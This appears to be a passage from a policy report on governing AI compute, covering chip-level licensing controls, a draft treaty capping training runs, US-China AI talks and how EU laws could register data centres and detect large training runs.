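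*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also suggests limits on a chip's speed, memory bandwidth and number format. Limiting the number format could slow AI training while still allowing some other work. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training does not, and an H100 is about 15 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A chip limited to 64-bit arithmetic would still be useful for weather forecasting but would be very slow at training a large model.

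Whoever holds the key that signs the licences could stop every chip that depends on them. Cryptographers can prevent this by dividing the key among, for example, five bodies, so that a licence needs any three of them to sign. A thief who stole two parts couldn't issue a licence, and if two bodies refused to sign, the other three still could.

The designers still have to decide what happens when too few of the five bodies agree. Chips that need a new licence to keep running would stop, while chips that run until three bodies sign an order to stop would continue. Someone who mainly fears a dangerous training run will prefer the first design, and someone who mainly fears abuse by governments will prefer the second.

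### How far the hardware has got

None of this hardware is ready to enforce a law. Ansari wrote in April 2026, citing Barnett and colleagues, that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand secret cheating by a state. Writing more than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They think adding such controls to existing chips would be quicker, taking one to two years if the authority already knew where the chips were.

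Ansari compares the weaknesses of the proposed designs. In Petrie's design, an attacker would have to defeat many security blocks, but these are spread across the chip without an enclosure to protect them. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but an attacker would need to defeat only that processor. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in the H100 so that a licence sets their maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest option because the chip's firmware, its built-in software, can access the counters. He would use it only where companies cooperate. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline to install new firmware.

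Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals in much the same way. This standard suits monitoring better than enforcement. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust the records since the last visit, but if the seal protected a limit on training, the owner may already have trained a model that exceeds it.

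Time is also short, because governments can put controls into most new chips only while a few companies make those chips. Ansari estimates that this period may last about as long as engineers need to develop the controls.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing instead.

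Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The Dublin company's run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would violate the treaty but fall below the Act's threshold. The authors count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the treaty's limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

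Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A run on 800 H100s reaches the lower limit after about nine hours. Developers would have to show their code and data to an international technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

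Every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The speed threshold is about one forty-seventh of the one in the American rule of November 2026. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips but might have to move small clusters into larger buildings and use them remotely.

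Under the draft treaty, if inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its chips would have to be switched off. A data centre could therefore operate only while inspectors were satisfied with it, whereas most regulation lets a business operate until an authority finds a violation. The draft also allows for devices that would let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely.

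The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could act only when they agreed. A country would have to let inspectors into a suspected secret site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year, but either member could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the other would promise not to obstruct.

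Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then use other means to disrupt the project.

The authors would also ban some research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years two H100s could do what 16 can do today, and an authority would eventually have to monitor home computers. The reasoning is sound if the trend continues, but the ban would extend regulation from data centres to what scientists may study and publish.

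The draft concentrates on training because of another assumption that is already out of date: its authors thought that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to contribute much to advancing superintelligence themselves. If existing models can do a large part of AI research, an authority would also have to restrict inference, which the authors say would need more invasive controls. They acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty yet, and suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with measures to build trust.

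### A letter from employees, and the case for preparing first

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments for ways to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. In August, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with two articles. In the second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, and therefore whether pacing would do more good than harm.

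They recommend preparing now so that governments could act later. The preparations include keeping diplomatic options open and developing technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. If pacing became necessary, governments would first define the point at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. Beyond that point, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI.

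The think tank also worries that, if AI disrupts many people's lives, governments might respond with broad bans on new data centres, which would affect a hospital's computing as much as a dangerous research project. Fist and colleagues want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small.

The think tank's plan would change much less for a data centre operator than the draft treaty would. At first, AI companies would mainly have to disclose more. The think tank supports legal duties to disclose how companies manage the risks of automated research, and points to the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The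 bill would cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, which the EU's AI Act may not, but its rules would still apply to models rather than data centres.

The later stage would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. An inspector may be able to recognise a month of training from power readings, but thousands of copies of a model might use power in much the same way whether they are writing code for AI research, for safety tests or for a bank. This difficulty is a good reason to work on verification early, but also to doubt that the technology will be ready in time.

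The three proposals differ mainly in how much evidence of danger they require. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a ban now. The employees want governments to be able to slow development, and the Institute for Progress would prepare the tools without yet deciding to use them. Its plan is the easiest to adopt because it commits governments to the least. But if the institute has underestimated the speed of progress, governments may still be preparing when they need to act.

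### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The treaty and any similar agreement would depend on the United States and China. On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November.

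Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

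Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

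As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but their announced aims do not include limiting training or inspecting each other's chips. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Even the warning system would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw some value in the talks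 as a way to build confidence, and Scher and colleagues would also start with confidence-building.

### Power, censorship and trade

An authority that can stop a country's AI computing has power over everyone who depends on it. Under the draft treaty, a French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s a month, would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. French voters would probably object to this.

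Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because to anyone else the system would give governments new powers to prevent something that may never happen.

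Regulation can also concentrate power in companies. A licence that costs $1 million would hardly matter to the owner of Colossus 2, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. If compute providers have to suspend customers, SpaceXAI could end up cutting off its competitor Anthropic. One of Fist and colleagues' criteria is that a policy should not create mechanisms likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few firms. An independent authority could reduce the danger by deciding on suspensions itself, so that the host only carries them out.

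A government might also use its powers to silence people. It could call a newspaper's AI service a security risk and tell the provider to block it. The best protection is a narrow trigger that depends on the amount and type of computing, not on what a model outputs. A power to suspend undeclared training on more than 10,000 chips would be of little use against a newspaper. The law would also have to make the trigger hard to change. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could alter the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

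The draft treaty does not limit the grounds on which an American or Chinese inspector may refuse a training run, so either could hold up a rival country's model for commercial reasons. The developer's government could start a dispute, but resolving it could take several months, and that delay might be all the inspector's country wanted. Approval could become automatic after a deadline, but then a dangerous run could go ahead because the inspectors were slow.

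Countries that restrict their own companies may also fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they concluded that any halt has to be global. The Institute for Progress instead proposes extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. Extending the lead can conflict with negotiating, since export controls are one way to preserve it and have become a source of friction in the talks. For a smaller economy, the danger is that developers will rent their chips elsewhere.

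### Mistaken shutdowns

An authority will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it monitors 1,000 data centres, one of which is hiding a training run. With the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the authority could expect about one false alarm on the first day from the other 999 sites and, in the hardest case, slightly less than one true alarm. If it shut down every site that raised an alarm, more than half of the shutdowns would be mistakes. An authority should therefore have independent evidence before it stops any computing.

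How courts can help depends on the size of the site. At a site with 10,000 chips, a judge has time to hear both sides before a suspension. At Colossus 2, the authority might have to act within hours and go to court afterwards. Its suspension order could then expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The order could also stop only the suspected training run, which can resume from its last checkpoint, and leave the models that serve users running.

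The law could also require the government to pay compensation for mistaken shutdowns. Scher and colleagues note that the American constitution already requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, though a temporary shutdown might not count as taking it. Under such a law, mistakenly shutting down Colossus 2 for one day could cost the government $71 million, which would give officials a strong reason to stop only the job they suspected.

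## Which European laws reach a data centre, and where a new rule could go

The European Commission can make a company withdraw an AI model from the EU market, but it has no similar power over the building where the company trained the model. Several other European laws place duties on data centres. They exist to save electricity, to protect networks from attack and, in the case of a law proposed in June 2026, to get more data centres built.

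### What the Commission can demand from a model provider

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, mainly through four articles. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. This can include some facts about data centres. Suppose a provider says it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 6.3 million H100-hours. The Commission could ask the provider for its cloud invoices, and if they showed 9 million hours, the provider would have to explain the difference. But the request goes to the provider, and the cloud company does not have to answer it.

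If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

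Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules, misleads the Commission, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. For a small firm, the maximum is €15 million, roughly the cost of renting the chips for one training run of 10^25 FLOP at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour.

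### Access to the machines that host a model

An implementing regulation, which fills in the details of a law, sets out how evaluations under the AI Act work. When the Commission consulted on the draft, the law firm CMS pointed out that providers might have to give access to their hosting infrastructure as well as source code and model weights. That requirement could have been the start of data centre inspections under the Act.

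Article 2 of the final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps the wording, so an evaluation may involve "access to the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and may receive every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

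An evaluator with this access could learn a lot, including how many chips a model runs on and whether the public gets the same version that the company tested. But the regulation does not allow officials to enter premises. The EU's Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms, so the legislators knew how to write such a power but left it out of the AI Act's rules on models. The Commission could hardly have added it in a regulation that only settles the details. The comparison with employees also suggests remote access, since engineers who work on rented machines usually log in from elsewhere and many have probably never visited the building.

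The wording also refers to hosting, and a company may host a model somewhere other than where it trained it. The training cluster may be working on the next model by the time an evaluation starts. Any access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, which concerns one particular model, so the Commission could not use it to find out what else a data centre was doing.

A host that is not the provider has no duties under the regulation. If the Commission wanted access to OpenAI's models at Abilene, OpenAI would have to make sure that no "technical or other constraints" seriously impeded the evaluation. If Oracle, which owns the machines, refused to cooperate, the Commission could fine OpenAI but not Oracle. OpenAI therefore has a reason to require this access in its contract with Oracle.

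In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. One example in the regulation is keeping a model off the market. The list of measures is not exhaustive, so the Commission might try to order a provider to pause the training of a new version.

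### Energy reports

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 comes closest to creating a European register of data centres. It requires reports from sites whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. By the server figure used earlier, that is about 390 H100s, so the directive covers much smaller sites than an AI register with a threshold of 10,000 H100s would. It exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

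Under rules the Commission adopted in 2024, operators send each calendar year's figures to a European database by 15 May of the next year, directly or through a national scheme. They report each site's name, location, owner and operator, its installed power, and its energy and water use. They also report the total capacity of their servers and storage, and their data traffic. The server figure comes from a general benchmark not designed to measure AI chips. Operators do not have to list their chips by model, name their customers or say how much of the work is AI. The public sees only combined figures, while the Commission and the national authorities keep those for each site confidential.

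An authority looking for AI clusters could use the database as a list of addresses, if the law let it reuse data that operators supplied for another purpose. The installed power would show which sites were big enough to matter, and the names of the owner and operator would show whom to ask about the chips.

### Cybersecurity inspections

NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, applies to medium-sized and larger cloud companies and data centre operators. They register with a national authority, giving their name, address, contact details, internet address ranges and the countries where they offer services. When they discover a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. In its negotiating position on simplifying these rules, the Council proposed a separate entry point for incident reports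 in each country instead of a single European one, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

Cybersecurity supervisors can inspect large operators on site, including at random, which the AI Office cannot do. They can also order security audits and demand documents. But an inspector would check things like door locks, backups and plans for dealing with an attack. The operator would not have to explain why one customer had rented 10,000 chips unless the answer mattered for security.

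The supervisor may not be in the same country as the data centre. Cloud and data centre companies generally answer to the authority in the country where they have their main European establishment, so an Irish authority could be responsible for a company with machines in Sweden. NIS2's definition of a data centre service also excludes data centres that companies run for their own use, so a developer that built one might have no duties under the directive unless it was covered for another reason.

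Other EU laws affect cloud companies without requiring them to tell officials what their machines compute. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (June 2026) mentions several, including one that requires cloud companies critical to the financial sector to manage risks and test how they respond to incidents, and another that helps customers switch between providers. In November 2025, the Commission also began investigating whether two cloud companies should come under the EU's competition rules for dominant digital platforms.

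### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission made this proposal on 3 June 2026 because it thinks Europe has too few data centres and depends too heavily on foreign cloud companies. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The proposal is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. This would cost about €200 billion, mostly private money, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026).

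Each member state where companies are building data centres would designate at least one "acceleration zone". In these zones, a single office would help operators with all their permits, and the authorities would have to decide on a complete application within 12 months. The authorities would learn where a site was and how much power it needed. For any sustainability requirements, they would use 14 of the indicators that operators already report under the energy rules. Those indicators do not include the number of AI chips.

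A separate part of the proposal would create four levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services that public bodies buy. For the three higher levels, an independent auditor would examine the cloud company every year, with access to its data and premises. The auditor would check, for example, whether a foreign government could access customers' data or interrupt the service. The audit would not cover a private company that rented chips to train a model.

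Article 15 is the part of the proposal most relevant to AI oversight. It would require the Commission to monitor the EU's computing capacity, the demand for it and the gap between the two, but it would not require operators to supply any figures. The Commission's article-by-article summary of the proposal lists no duty to report chips, large customers or AI workloads. One recital suggests exploring "secure and verifiable compute approaches" for the use of AI in sensitive contexts. Some of the same technology could help inspectors check workloads, though the Commission seems to have meant it to protect users.

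As of early December 2026, the proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November, but it is not the Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A week later, the Parliament's research service (EPRS) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

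The member states are working in the Council on their own draft, which leaves out defence and national security. The Parliament's negotiators would include both and would also make private companies in critical sectors assess how much sovereignty their cloud services need. These details come from *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* by techUK, a British industry association that opposes parts of the draft because its members could lose business. None of the changes that Matheson and techUK describe would require operators to report chips, customers or AI workloads.

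### The same training run in Sweden and in Texas

Suppose an unknown firm rents 10,000 H100s in a Swedish data centre for all of March 2027. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, the firm can train a model with about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold. The firm does not offer the model in the EU. Suppose another company trains an identical model in Texas that month and sells it in Europe.

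| Authority | Sweden, model not offered in the EU | Texas, model sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Nothing, unless somebody tips it off | A notice within two weeks, then the safety framework and a Model Report |
| Energy authorities | The site's energy use in 2027, by 15 May 2028 | Nothing about the training site |
| Cybersecurity supervisor | The host's registration details, and any significant incident within 24 hours | Nothing about the training site |
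| Authorities under the proposed cloud act | The site's permits and power needs, if it is in an acceleration zone | Nothing about the training site |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | The customer's identity before the rental starts, if its parent company is Chinese and the host applies for a licence | Nothing under the rule of November 2026, which covers data centres abroad |

The firm in Sweden can argue that it is not a provider because it has not placed a model on the EU market. It may not even have a "general-purpose AI model" in the legal sense, because the Act's definition (quoted here from Springlex, an unofficial online copy) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. That argument is weaker if the firm has finished its research and uses the model every day in its business. The AI Office could still write to the firm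 if it heard a rumour, but it would have to show that the firm was a provider before fining it.

The energy report would arrive more than 13 months after the training ended, and it would reveal little. If the servers ran at full power, they used about 9.5 gigawatt-hours in March. If the host kept them equally busy for other customers for the rest of the year, it would report about 112 gigawatt-hours for the servers, whether they spent March on a secret training run or on weather forecasts. A sharp rise could attract attention if the hall had been empty before, but any new customer would have the same effect.

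The first European official to learn of the firm might be a cybersecurity supervisor. If hackers broke into the host's systems in March and stole the model, the host would probably have to report the break-in within a day of discovering it. The supervisor might then ask which customers were affected. If the thief instead used an employee's stolen password, the host might notice nothing and have nothing to report. The Swedish police could demand the host's records in a criminal investigation, but none of these laws makes it a crime to train a model in secret.

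If the firm belonged to a Chinese group, the host would need a US licence, because 10,000 H100s are about 13 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. US officials could then know the customer's name before the training started, while the AI Office, the Swedish authorities and the Commission's energy department would not.

In the Texan case, the AI Office gets far more information because the company sells the model in Europe, even though the machines are some 8,000 kilometres from Brussels. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its documents available and cooperates with the AI Office. If the company knows in February that the training run will cross the threshold, its notice could be due before training begins. The Commission could later ask for invoices from the data centre or access to the machines that host the model, and could restrict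 sales in Europe if the company refused.

The Texan model may serve European customers from a data centre in Sweden. The operator would report the site's energy use, but not the name of the model. The AI Office might have the model's documents and the energy database might have the site's address, but neither set of records would necessarily show that the model runs there.

### Options for a new rule

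Legislators could fill these gaps in several places. The table gives a rough judgement of each option, and the last column shows how far that option would conflict with the aim of attracting data centres.

| Option | Legal basis | Where it applies | What an authority could learn | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the code of practice | Article 56 of the AI Act | Signatories' models, wherever they train them | Which sites and operators a signatory used | Very low |
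| Amend the AI Act | Article 114 of the EU treaty | Sites in the EU and models sold there | Who the largest customers are | Medium |
| Add reporting to the cloud act | Article 114 of the EU treaty | Sites in the EU | Number, type and owner of AI chips | Low for chips, medium for customers |
| Extend the energy database | The EU's energy powers | Sites in the EU above 500 kilowatts | Number and type of AI chips, once a year | Low |
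| Conditions on AI gigafactories | Funding contracts | A few subsidised sites | Chips, customers and workloads | Low |
| International agreement | The EU's power to conclude treaties | All participating countries | Whatever the parties agree to share | Low, if competing countries take part |

**A revised code** could commit signatories to telling the AI Office where they trained a model, who ran the machines and how many chip-hours the training took. A statement from the operator would make the figures more credible. This change would help with the Texan model but not with the Swedish firm, which has no reason to sign. The Commission may also have a binding option, because Article 53 lets it update the list of documents that providers must keep, without a new law, in response to technological developments. It could argue that training across several sites is such a development and add the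 location of the machines to the list. Providers would have to comply even if they had not signed the code, but the duty would apply to no one else.

**An amendment to the AI Act** could cover the Swedish case. One version would require anyone who trains a model above the threshold in the EU to notify the AI Office, whether or not they intend to sell it. The firm might ignore this duty, so a second version would also place a duty on the host. It could require hosts to report any customer that used more than 3.5 million H100-hours, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The Swedish firm would pass that mark on the fifteenth day. If the host had two weeks to report it, the AI Office might hear of the run just before it ended. For earlier notice, hosts would have to report when a customer ordered a large number of chips, before the work began.

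The legal basis is not entirely certain. A law under Article 114 has to improve the internal market, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising because much of the ban did not serve this purpose. Legislators would have to show that member states were likely to adopt conflicting rules on checking compute customers. That would be easier if one or two states had already begun adopting such rules, but it should still be possible, as NIS2 shows. The larger obstacle is political, because few governments will want to add duties to an Act they have only just simplified.

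A rule on customers is also the rule most likely to drive business away. A developer that wanted to keep its plans from officials could rent the same chips in Britain or Texas. Hosts might fairly object that they were losing customers while the training went ahead anyway. But most customers would use far fewer than 3.5 million chip-hours, and the American rule already requires hosts that use American chips to find out a good deal about their customers.

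**The Cloud and AI Development Act** offers better timing because the Parliament and the member states are still negotiating it. Article 15 already tells the Commission to measure computing capacity, and an amendment could give it the means. For example, operators with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could report once a year how many AI chips they have, what type they are, and who owns them. This would serve the law's own purpose, because the Commission can't measure the gap in capacity without knowing how many chips Europe has. The text would also have to allow the AI Office to use the figures.

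This seems the most promising place for a register. At the earlier price of $41,000 per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s costs about $410 million to equip. Reporting the number of chips each year would hardly affect the decision to build it, since the owner already has that figure in its accounts. The Parliament's negotiators say they want to attract investment, so they may still resist anything that looks like a new burden. One compromise would be to ask operators for the figures only in exchange for a fast permit in an acceleration zone. The register would then omit existing sites and those outside the zones.

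Van Lanschot has warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off". A register would suit that concern quite well because it would show, for instance, how many European chips depend on an American supplier that needs a licence for its next delivery. It would show that the unknown firm had rented 10,000 of them only if operators also had to name their largest customers.

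**The energy database** could give the Commission much the same count of chips. Operators already report to it on a set form by a set deadline, and the Commission could probably add an indicator without an entirely new law. A chip count is plausibly relevant to energy policy because it helps show how much computing a site gets from its electricity. A company could challenge a duty to report its customers' names, which have no such relevance. The figures would arrive only once a year, which is often enough for a register but too slow to follow a month-long training run.

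**Public funding** gives governments more freedom, because they can attach conditions to their money. On 30 July 2026, the Commission opened a call for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for AI. It hopes to raise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Under the Commission's 2025 action plan, each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips.

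The funding contracts could require an inventory of chips, checks on large customers and prompt notice of large training runs. They could also let researchers test fast power meters at the site. Private partners, whose money is essential to the plan, might object if the conditions made the site harder to rent out. The Swedish firm would choose a data centre without public funding. The main benefit would be that officials would learn which checks worked and what they cost before anyone imposed them on the whole industry.

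**An international agreement** is the only option that could give European officials information about an American data centre from the company that runs it. It would also weaken the argument that strict rules drive investment abroad. The EU can conclude treaties, but its member states would insist on a say in anything touching national security, and President Trump opposes global rules on AI. A smaller agreement might be possible first. The Bureau of Industry and Security may soon receive licence applications that name the Chinese customers of European data centres, and the Commission could ask the bureau to share them. The US government might want something in return, such as European help tracing smuggled chips, and the Commission would have more to offer if it had its own register.
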